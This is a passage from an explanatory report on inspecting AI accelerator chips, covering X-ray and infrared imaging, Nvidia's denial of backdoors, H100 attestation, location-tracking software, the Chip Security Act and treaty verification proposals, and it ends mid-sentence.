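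This picture is still flat, with all the layers of wiring overlapping. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early experiment in which PSI scanned a 500 by 290 micrometre area of a 110 nm chip in 70 minutes, at 40 nm resolution. The chip was PSI's own, so the researchers could lay its design file over the image and identify parts of the circuit, but they could not examine one layer separately. To separate the layers, they have to rotate the sample, repeat the scan at hundreds or thousands of angles, and calculate a three-dimensional image from all the scans, as a hospital CT scanner does.

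### Pillars cut from chips

For a study published in 2017, the team bought an Intel Pentium G3260, a 22 nm processor, from a local shop for about $50. They removed the packaging and cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide, which Levi and Aeppli, who both worked on the project, call a "destructive step". The X-rays they used penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so a whole chip turned edge-on to the beam would have blocked them. The measurement didn't damage the pillar, but preparing it had already destroyed the processor.

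The project's publicity used "non-destructive" less carefully. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible* calls the method non-destructive and, in the same paragraph, says that the researchers had cut out the pillar beforehand. Both statements are true if the word refers only to the measurement. Unlike delayering, the measurement leaves the pillar intact, so other researchers can image it again or examine it with a different instrument.

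*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reports a resolution of 14.6 nm in every direction. The measurement and the processing each took about 24 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*. The researchers could follow individual copper wires about 45 nm wide through the pillar, though the transistors were rather blurry.

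Levi and Aeppli write that when the team imaged similar pillars from other companies' chips, the details were "like fingerprints" and revealed a lot about how each chip was made. Even a sample this small may therefore be enough to check a claim about a chip's provenance, though not to search for hidden circuits.

In 2024 the group improved the resolution to 4 nm. It had found that slight wobbles in the X-ray beam were blurring the patterns. The researchers used a faster detector to take many short exposures at each point, then used software to determine the beam's position in each exposure and add together those with the same position. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours.

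The sample was again a pillar, but less than 5 micrometres wide. At the H100's average density of about 98 transistors per square micrometre, a pillar that wide would contain fewer than 2,000 transistors. Finer resolution also makes thick samples harder to image. The depth that stays in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 14.6 to 4 nm cuts it by a factor of (14.6 / 4)² ≈ 13. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different reconstruction method increases this depth by at least a factor of ten.

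### Flat chips and the 2019 method

Holler's group had meanwhile built an instrument for imaging flat chips. It uses ptychographic X-ray laminography, which tilts the chip so that the beam passes through at an angle, then rotates the chip in its own plane. Because the X-rays don't have to travel through the chip's full width, researchers don't need to cut out a pillar.

The silicon still has to be thin. The researchers polished the back of their first sample, a 16 nm logic chip, until only 20 micrometres of silicon remained. The beam met the chip's axis of rotation at 61°, so its path through the silicon was 20 / cos 61° ≈ 41 micrometres long. If the penetration depth of 30 micrometres has its usual meaning, the share of X-rays that got through the silicon was

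e^(−41/30) ≈ 25%

At the same angle, silicon 0.3 millimetres thick would let through about one X-ray photon in a billion. The method is "non-destructive" in that it leaves all the die's circuits in place, although someone must first take the die out of its package and grind away most of its silicon. Aidukas and colleagues describe imaging chips under operating conditions as a "future possibility".

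*Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a laboratory instrument that produces X-rays with an electron microscope's beam, so it does not need a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator like PSI's). The paper calls the approach non-destructive because the measurement is repeatable, even though the chip stops working during preparation. An inspector who has promised to return a working AI accelerator would need a stricter definition.

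The table compares the published scans. Its last row shows how many regions the size of each scan would cover the H100's die, which is 814 square millimetres.

| | 2017 | 2019, overview | 2019, close-up | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region imaged | Pillar 10 µm wide | 300 × 300 µm | 40 µm wide | Pillar under 5 µm wide |
| Resolution | 14.6 nm | 500 nm | 18.9 nm | 4 nm |
| Measuring time | About 24 hours | 30 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours |
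| Preparation | Pillar cut out | Silicon thinned to 20 µm | Silicon thinned to 20 µm | Pillar cut out |
| Regions in an H100 die | About 10 million | About 9,000 | At least 500,000 | More than 40 million |

Levi and Aeppli's article appeared under the claim that no trade secret or hardware Trojan can hide from the method. They write that it can map all the wiring in the most complex processors, and that this currently takes "more than a day". But the larger of their own two scans covered less than a tenth of a square millimetre, at a resolution too coarse to show the finest wires. The instrument can move a chip far enough to scan 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, less than a fifth of the H100's area, but they call scanning that whole area at the highest resolution "impractical" and recommend zooming in on a region of interest instead.

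Press coverage has also confused the two methods. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* describes the flat-chip method as improving from 19 nm to 4 nm, but PSI's account shows that the 4 nm image came from a pillar.

Zooming in would suit an inspector who already knows where to look. At the H100's density, one of James Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks would fill a square about 20 micrometres wide, which would fit comfortably within the close-up region from 2019. But the image may not be sharp enough. Holler and colleagues quote half-period resolutions, meaning the width of one line in the finest pattern of lines and gaps they can make out. A resolution of 18.9 nm therefore corresponds to wires that repeat every 37.8 nm, and the tightest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are finer than that, repeating every 32.5 nm.

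The tilted geometry also misses some viewing angles, so the image remains ambiguous in the direction of the chip's thickness even after 2,000 scans, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). The layers of metal connect to each other in that direction.

Two episodes give some idea of what the method can detect. In the first, the researchers changed one detail in the design file for the lowest wiring layer, much as Thorben Moos later did in Bochum, and compared the file with the image. The difference was immediately obvious, but this was a single change, and Levi and Aeppli give no rate of false alarms. The second was accidental. Before the first scan, the team had marked the chip with a small platinum cross. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos recall in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray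 3D imaging* that the cross did not show up in the flat images. It appeared only in the three-dimensional reconstruction. An inspector who took only flat images to save time could evidently miss a real structure with weak contrast.

### Can X-ray imaging get fast enough?

In 2017 Anthony Levi told IEEE Spectrum that after a few more years of such work "you'll pop in your chip and out comes the schematic". But Dick James, by then an emeritus fellow at TechInsights, thought chipmakers were already shrinking features faster than the method was improving. He thought it would be most useful for older designs, such as some military and space chips, where an examiner could compare the whole chip with its plans.

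James's view has held up better so far. In a 2025 paper, Aidukas, Levi and colleagues write that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". They propose using the fact that a chip's wires run mostly in straight lines and flat layers, which could let the instrument reconstruct the circuit from less data. Collecting less data would also reduce the dose of X-rays, which can damage or deform the sample.

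Brighter machines would help as well. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the Swiss Light Source, due for completion in 2025, could in theory shorten the 40-hour measurement to an hour. Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics to eventually increase the flow of X-rays 10,000-fold. Even then, they forecast that surveying a one-square-centimetre chip at 250 nm resolution would take just under 30 hours. At that resolution an examiner could see large blocks and the thicker upper wires but could not trace the circuit. A US team described in ISI's *In the News* aims to image one square centimetre at better than 10 nm within 25 days. That area is about an eighth of the H100's die, and the announcement does not report that anyone has met the target.

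An inspector would also have to get the chip to one of these machines. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, points out that a sample sent to Switzerland passes through many strangers' hands on the way there and back. Someone could swap the chip in transit, so even a perfect image might show the wrong one.

### Infrared light through the back of a chip

Andrew Huang, a hardware designer known as "bunnie", wanted ordinary owners to be able to check a chip already soldered into a product. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Camera sensors can detect a little light in that range, but manufacturers fit a filter that blocks it. Huang removed the filter and shone 1,070 nm light at the back of a chip. The light passed through the silicon, bounced off the lowest layers of metal and returned to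 the camera.

The image is faint because the sensor works at about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about a hundredth of that in an ordinary photograph, and exposures of several seconds make up for this. This is the only method described here that is non-destructive in the everyday sense, since it requires no cutting, grinding or unsoldering and the chip works as before. An inspector could photograph an accelerator and then have the same unit sign an attestation.

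Light with a wavelength of about a micrometre can't show much detail below that size. Huang's picture of a touchscreen controller from older iPhones was 2,330 pixels wide for a chip 3.9 millimetres wide, so each pixel covered

3.9 mm / 2,330 ≈ 1.67 micrometres

A typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, or half a pixel. A viewer can count the memories, data converters and input and output circuits, but ordinary logic appears only as a texture whose brightness depends on the gates and wiring. Huang adds that neither infrared imaging nor X-ray ptychography would reveal a change made only to transistor doping.

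Huang's case for such coarse pictures depends on combining them with electronic self-tests. A self-test can exercise gates that are too small to photograph, but an added circuit might supply the right answers in their place. If designers make the test hard enough to fake, that circuit has to be big enough to show in infrared. By Huang's rough calculation, for this to work on a 28 nm chip, the test would need only a few extra bits of stored information, and chips on newer nodes would need more.

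This is a reasonable division of labour, but it requires the designer's help before manufacture. Most proposals for AI chips are also meant for a different user. Huang intends IRIS for owners who trust nobody else, least of all the chip's vendor, whereas an export regulator distrusts the owner. The regulator could still bring its own camera and use IRIS during an on-site visit.

### A chip made to be inspected

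Huang has since helped bring to market a chip that suits the method. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* offered it on a small circuit board in a campaign funded in March 2026. Most of the design source for the chip's computing logic is public. TSMC makes the chip on a 22 nm process, and its package leaves the back of the silicon bare and polished. Crowd Supply lists the board at about $9, while an earlier device, Precursor, cost about $600 and used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure. Owners of the new chip give up that control, and the polished back is meant to partly make up for the loss.

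In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang used the chip to examine how much memory a designer could have hidden in it. Trusted start-up procedures often wipe or measure all of a computer's memory so that no foreign code can survive there. But they cover only the memory that the software is written to account for, and a few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use.

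A photograph can narrow this down. A block of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, needs circuits to select and amplify its bits, and those are large enough to see. Huang describes a block with 1,024 rows of 32 bits, or 4,096 bytes, in which the individual memory cells are too small to see but 16 of the circuits that serve the columns are visible on each side. A wider block would have more of these circuits, and an extra block would be obvious even with a basic home camera. The number of blocks in the images matched the number in the source code.

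Memory rows are harder to count because they are invisible at this resolution, so Huang infers their number from the design. Someone who could get the factory to make a custom memory might add a row. Huang first calls detecting it "a coin toss", but then says it would probably show at 22 nm. Inspection reduces the amount of memory that could stay hidden from several kilobytes to "at most a few dozen bytes".

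Huang thinks that is worth having even without full proof. An attacker would need a custom memory and somewhere to put the logic that uses it, and would gain very little space. An inspector could also send any suspicious chip for destructive analysis. The argument is convincing for hidden programs, which need room, but weaker for secrets because, as Huang acknowledges, a few dozen bytes can hold a cryptographic key. The post shows a matching count, but it gives no detection rate because nobody planted extra memory for Huang to find.

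The limits are less settled for logic. Huang wrote on bunniestudios in April 2024 that the next step was to train software to count the gates in each region. He hoped "someday" to put rigorous bounds on the circuitry that could pass a self-test while hiding a Trojan.

### Coolers, stacked dies and attached memory

Size should be less of an obstacle for infrared than for X-rays. Huang's automated microscope takes pictures 0.8 millimetres wide, and software joins them together. A chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres needs a few hundred pictures. Huang estimates that the largest chips would produce around 100 gigabytes of images, which one desktop computer could hold in memory. Huang's workshop is above an underground railway station, so the microscope runs at night to avoid vibration.

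An accelerator's finer circuits would make the logic even harder to distinguish, but Huang expects to be able to estimate the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns even below 10 nm. The inspector would need something to compare the result with. With closed designs, Huang writes, "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for". Nvidia could supply a list of its memory blocks and their sizes without revealing the circuits around them. Even without a list, an inspector could photograph every accelerator in a room and look for one that differs from the rest, which is impossible with methods that destroy their samples.

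Image quality also depends on the silicon. Huang found that TSMC's chips image well, while Intel seems to use more heavily doped wafers, which scatter the light. A laser helps, but unthinned chips are difficult to image even with one. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, so they may image well too.

None of these experiments used a complete AI accelerator, so the effect of its other hardware is partly inferred. Infrared inspection needs a clear view of the back of the silicon. Some common packages leave it exposed to make cooling easier, but in a working server a cooler would normally cover it. An inspector would have to remove the cooler and any metal lid beneath it, then put both back. This would inconvenience the data centre but need not harm the chip.

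Stacked dies are a more serious problem. Infrared light reflects from the first dense metal it reaches, so a camera above a stack of high-bandwidth memory would probably show little below the top die. The processor beside the stack would still be visible if nothing covered it. X-rays go through metal, but a whole stack is far thicker than the 20 micrometres of silicon in PSI's flat sample, so an analyst would probably have to separate and thin the dies first.

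Newer chip manufacturing methods could also block imaging from the back. Huang images ordinary chips from the back partly because a grid of power wiring on the front hides the logic. Intel's 18A chips have power wiring on the back, which could hide the logic in the same way.

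## Nvidia's denial of backdoors and its location-checking software

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia's chips already contained hidden controls, while members of the US Congress wanted to make location checks compulsory. Nvidia flatly denied that its chips contained any hidden controls. The American pressure helped lead to new location-checking software, whose value depends on whether the features it relies on are present and work as claimed. Much of the evidence for Nvidia's denial and for the claims about the software is in firmware, keys, settings and network traffic, so a microscope can reveal only part of it.

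### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre GPU, to comply with US export rules, and the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025. That summer, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the chip to "safeguard the cybersecurity and data security of Chinese users", according to Fortune (2025). The regulator also cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips sold abroad, presumably a reference to the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced in May.

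Foster's public comments gave Chinese officials a better reason for suspicion than his bill did. A bill that would require a feature is weak evidence that the feature already exists, and if anything suggests that it doesn't. But shortly before introducing the bill, Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese officials could easily have taken this as an admission.

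A chip that can sign messages with its own key has something a location check needs, but it does not report its location until software requests a signed reply and sends the result somewhere. The signing capability alone therefore does not show that anyone has built a tracker.

Nvidia replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that "there are no back doors in NVIDIA chips" and denied that they contain kill switches or spyware. He argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper chip, introduced in 1993, in which researchers later found fundamental flaws.

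These are good reasons for Nvidia not to build a backdoor, but they are not evidence that it hasn't built one. Reber lists "independent validation" as part of good security but names no outside body that has examined the H20. The post also cites no teardown, audit or test results. The Clipper chip example slightly supports suspicions of a backdoor, because a US agency was behind that chip.

The denial covers backdoors, which give someone hidden access, kill switches, which let someone disable the chip remotely, and spyware, which secretly sends information out. Reber objects to controls that are wired into the chip and beyond the owner's reach, but not to "optional software features, controlled by the user". The denial does not address Nvidia's open control over firmware. Its GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a future update from Nvidia could change how a chip behaves.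 An update that the owner knowingly installs is not a backdoor in Reber's sense, but a government that distrusts Nvidia would want to inspect the updates as well as the chips.

### What a teardown of an H20 could show

Some of the Chinese suspicions are fairly easy to check. A satellite positioning receiver, for example, would need an antenna and probably its own chip, and a product teardown would have a good chance of finding them.

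A circuit hidden on the die would be much harder to find. Only Nvidia and its manufacturer would have the reference layout, and comparing H20s with one another would not expose a circuit that Nvidia had put in all of them.

A kill switch might also have no circuits of its own. A GPU needs circuits that lower its speed, cut power to idle sections and reject firmware with a bad signature. Firmware could use these to stop the chip, and an examiner who traced every wire correctly would find nothing unusual. One well-documented hidden circuit would refute Nvidia's denial. Finding none would make a backdoor with its own circuits less likely, but only in the unit the lab destroyed.

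News of Nvidia's location software in December 2025 caused further suspicion in Beijing despite the company's denial of backdoors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In July 2026 Beijing also denounced a plan to add three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Chinese customers therefore still have a reason to care whether the denial is true.

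### What outsiders learned about the H100's security features

Researchers can learn a good deal about a closed chip without opening it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University set out to reconstruct how confidential mode works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's published overviews showed the system's main security processors in diagrams but barely explained what each one did.

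The researchers could not see inside the GPU, so they monitored the software that communicates with it. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the program through which a server's operating system controls the GPU, and the researchers added recording code to it. For closed-source programs, they loaded modified libraries that let them observe events indirectly. They then compared their recordings with Nvidia's patents, a white paper, a conference talk and a post by one of its engineers on a developer forum.

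From this they worked out the order in which the security processors start. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, starts after that. Some systems also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware. An analyst could confirm that this controller was present just by opening the product and reading the part numbers.

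It is harder to tell which processor on the die does which job. In the conference talk, Nvidia attributed attestation to the FSP, but its patents attribute it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not settle the question from outside. They say it doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the part of the GPU that the system trusts. It would matter to someone examining the die under a microscope, who might spend months extracting the wrong block. The answer may also change between generations. In the later Blackwell GPUs, the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can take over some of the start-up work.

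The GSP's firmware is the clearest example of what a teardown would miss. Nvidia usually bundles it with new driver versions. Each time the system starts, the driver places the firmware in the server's memory, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature and copies the firmware in. An unpowered GPU in a laboratory would therefore not contain it. Even a perfect image of the die could not show which version had been running in the data centre, or what that version did.

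Settings can also be stored outside the die. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can store its confidential-mode setting in an attached EEPROM chip, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. Like the keys in Chipworks' encryption chip, a setting stored this way would not appear in pictures of the wiring.

### Testing from outside and the problem of absence

Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the GPU a server's owner can see. A server controls a GPU partly through registers, which it reaches through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The researchers read the whole range in steps of 4 bytes, which took

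16 × 1,024 × 1,024 / 4 = 4,194,304 reads

They did this once with confidential mode off and once with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads, or about 333,000, returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, a few returned errors, and only 1,042 returned anything else.

This supports Nvidia's claim that confidential mode hides most of the registers. It is good evidence about how the chip functions, and the researchers obtained it from a working chip without damaging it. But the public documents do not explain what each register does, and Gu and colleagues called on Nvidia to describe the 1,042 that stay readable. These are probably routine, since Nvidia says that some registers have to remain accessible so that operators can manage the GPU.

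A zero does not prove that a register is absent, because the GPU may be hiding one at that address. This hiding protects customers from a dishonest cloud company, but it also makes the chip harder for an outsider to search. In the software, the researchers identified six types of data path between the protected software and the GPU, but could not assess the one that belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing GPU programs, because much of CUDA's code is closed.

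### What a passed attestation covers

Attestation is meant to provide the information about firmware and settings that images can't show. Gu and colleagues traced how it works on the H100.

At start-up the GPU combines its fused secret key with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which signs the report:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file almost certainly changes the number. The verifier, a program on the customer's side, follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key's certificate up to Nvidia's root certificate, and uses an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then compares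 the records with Nvidia's reference values, and the GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

A pass is strong evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia has approved. Physical attacks aside, that is close to what an export regulator worried about altered firmware needs to know. It does not address the Chinese regulator's concern, because if Nvidia had put a kill switch into its official firmware, the reference values would match that firmware and the GPU would pass.

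### What Nvidia's location software reports

Nvidia has said less about its location software than about confidential mode. In the clearest statement, a spokesperson described the software to Tom's Hardware in December 2025 as a "customer-installed software agent" that uses "GPU telemetry to monitor fleet health, integrity, and inventory". Telemetry here means readings that a GPU provides about itself. The Decoder reports that the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, also uses the GPU's confidential computing features and does not rely on GPS.

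These descriptions suggest that the agent, an ordinary program, runs on the server's main processor (the host), while the GPU supplies readings and can sign evidence about its identity and firmware. The operator sees the health, integrity and inventory of its GPUs. The spokesperson's statement does not mention location, and Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that feature. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did confirm to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

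Nvidia does not say in its statement where the location check takes place. The GPU might sign its reply to each ping, or the agent might measure the network delay and attach the result to the GPU's identity. In the second case, a regulator would have to trust the host as well as the chip, because a GPU's attestation does not cover every program on the server. A customer can check both the host and the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor signs a measurement of the protected virtual machine and the GPU signs its own report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only if the checks succeed. In its statement, Nvidia does not mention a check like this for the machine that runs the location agent.

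Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres in a similar way. That suggests the technique works for an owner who wants to find its own chips. But a smuggler wants to hide them, and software that customers install cannot report on a GPU whose owner never installed the software.

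In Nvidia's denial, Reber defended software that was optional and under the user's control, but Nvidia now requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Faisal writes that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits. These customers know about the software, so it is not spyware in the usual sense.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, does not require a tracker in the silicon. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Location pings and periodic on-site audits qualify, and Newsroom America also lists attestations by companies. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, and within a year of enactment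 it would have to require a mechanism for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

A chip could therefore comply with the Act without any new circuitry. If the department chose audits, an analyst would find no difference between a compliant chip and a non-compliant one by taking them apart. If it chose location pings, a GPU already on sale might need only new software. The reference to techniques already feasible makes a software-only change more likely, since new accelerators take time to design and manufacture.

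Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, rightly points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. The smuggler in Malaysia waited until the inspection was over. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October 2026. It was still undecided whether the final package would include the chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for them for the first time on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's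 approval as the last one needed. The final text was still not public on 4 December, so it may differ from the committee's version.

Scott's committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on the same day. Huang said that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The March text is looser because it allows warehouse audits, which don't require tagging chips.

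### Is location checking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, recalled in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

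Foster sponsors the bill and has an obvious interest in showing that it can work, so the account would be weak evidence on its own. It is more credible because Nvidia decided later that month to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, and a company is unlikely to require software that it considers infeasible. The association's feasibility objection is also weaker against the March text, which requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The "untested" complaint is more serious, because software that works for cooperative customers may still fail against an owner who is trying to deceive it, and Foster does not address that in the quotation.

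The most detailed independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026. They judged tracking methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether a regulator could verify the result. Location pings did better than inventory software, other ways of locating a chip, and inspections by mail or video. Visits by inspectors were also feasible, but pings cost less and would be easier to extend as the number of chips grows. *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

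They support such a system with reservations. They expect it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but they also find significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention. They would let companies try different methods before the Bureau of Industry and Security settles on one.

CSET also wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be and check that it is there, even after several changes of owner. This would help with GPUs whose owners never install the agent, because a missing report is suspicious only if someone has a record of the chip and expects it to report. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a certified third party run the servers. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own product, so a regulator who relied on it would depend on the company whose sales the regulator was checking.

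### Evidence beyond the microscope

Nvidia's location claim combines several smaller claims, most of which are not about circuits.

| Part of the claim | What a teardown could show | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU can sign a reply | The signing circuits, if the analyst can identify them | A valid signature from a working GPU |
| The key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU | Nothing conclusive | Nvidia's chain of certificates |
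| The GPU is running approved firmware | Nothing | Attestation |
| The software works out the right country | Nothing | Source code; trials with GPUs in known places |
| The software sends only what Nvidia describes | Nothing | Source code; records of network traffic |
| The GPU is still where it was | Nothing | Repeated checks; visits by inspectors |

The trials would be the simplest of these to arrange. An auditor could put GPUs in several countries, run the software and count how often it gets the location wrong. This would measure the software's accuracy in normal use, but not against an owner who interferes with the network. A similar trial could not confirm the absence of a kill switch, because nobody outside Nvidia would know what was supposed to trigger it.

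Source code would help check both claims. An auditor could see what the location agent collects and where it sends the results, and could search the GPU's firmware for a command that disables the chip. But the auditor would also have to confirm that the published code produces the same program that Nvidia signs and distributes, and repeat that check for every update. Nvidia publishes the code for its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the firmware inside the security processors remains closed.

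A data centre can test a claim about spyware by logging every connection its servers make. Encryption may hide the contents, but the log still records where the data went, how much there was and when it left. If a group of H20s contacted an unexplained address, the Chinese regulator would have much more specific evidence than a bill in Congress. Logs with no unexplained connections are evidence against spyware only for the period they cover. They are weaker evidence against kill switches, because a chip waiting for a command need not send anything. An operator could also run the chips on an isolated network for a year. If they kept working, that would be evidence against a hidden licence that Nvidia must renew within that time.

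An auditor with the chip's layout, the firmware's source code and some working chips could compare a die with the layout, rebuild the firmware and check that the chips were running it. Nvidia might let a company do this under a confidentiality agreement. But it would have strong commercial reasons to refuse a laboratory that answered to the Chinese government, and that government would have little reason to trust a laboratory chosen by Nvidia.

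Any result could also become outdated. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If that became law, Nvidia would have to build something close to the control that Reber's post rejects, and an audit of an H20 from 2025 would not cover the chips that contained it.

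## Proposals to inspect sampled AI chips under an international agreement

A treaty could give a chipmaker such as Nvidia a reason to accept foreign inspectors. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train large AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and each might accept inspections in return for the right to inspect the other. No such agreement exists, but since 2023 researchers have published several plans for verifying one, and some involve picking chips at random and checking what is inside them.

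These researchers call the party that checks a claim the "verifier" and the party whose chips it checks the "prover". They often assume the prover is a state with a large budget, physical control of the chips and perhaps the chipmaker's help. The Bochum researchers could trust their reference layout, but a verifier facing a state may not be able to.

### What the inspectors would examine

The plans borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit declared sites and check each country's account of its nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts this approach to AI chips. Each country would declare where its chips are and give each one a unique identifier. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random, ask to see those chips, and check them for tampering. They would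 do this at data centres, at storage sites and soon after production. Video cameras and human informants would also help detect cheating. Baker considers inspecting the chipmaking machines too, but expects that to be harder, more disruptive and more likely to expose secrets. Baker presents the scheme to show that such checks are possible and does not recommend it as a policy.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that every chip's firmware occasionally save a fingerprint of the AI model in the chip's memory. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the saved fingerprints, and look for signs of tampering with the logging. Shavit expects this to work because most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. The party being inspected could send its chips to a neutral site if it did not want inspectors in its data centres. Shavit estimates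 that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about two hours per chip in a 2,000-hour working year. The plan does not call for delayering, which would take longer than that.

An undamaged chip may still have left the factory without a required feature. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore propose that inspectors visit chip factories and check a sample of chips for the required mechanisms partway through production. A half-built chip has less wiring over its transistors, so it might be easier to examine, but the inspection would not cover anything the factory added afterwards.

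In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors start even earlier, by reviewing the chip designs for backdoors. Inspectors would then confirm that a small number of randomly chosen finished chips matched those designs. Scher and Thiergart think many such tests might be necessary during development. They cite a count of fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to visit.

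*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow fewer inspections. Once the coalition relied on those mechanisms, someone would have to check that the chips contained them.

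### Four steps for trusting a chip

The fullest account of how to inspect sampled chips is in an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025). The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. Only one layer depends on security features in the AI chips, while two use separate devices attached to the chips and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

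To rely on the features in the chips, a verifier has to trust everything from the software down to the circuits. The appendix sets out four steps and marks with a star the options that are technically challenging or ambitious. For the hardware, they are:

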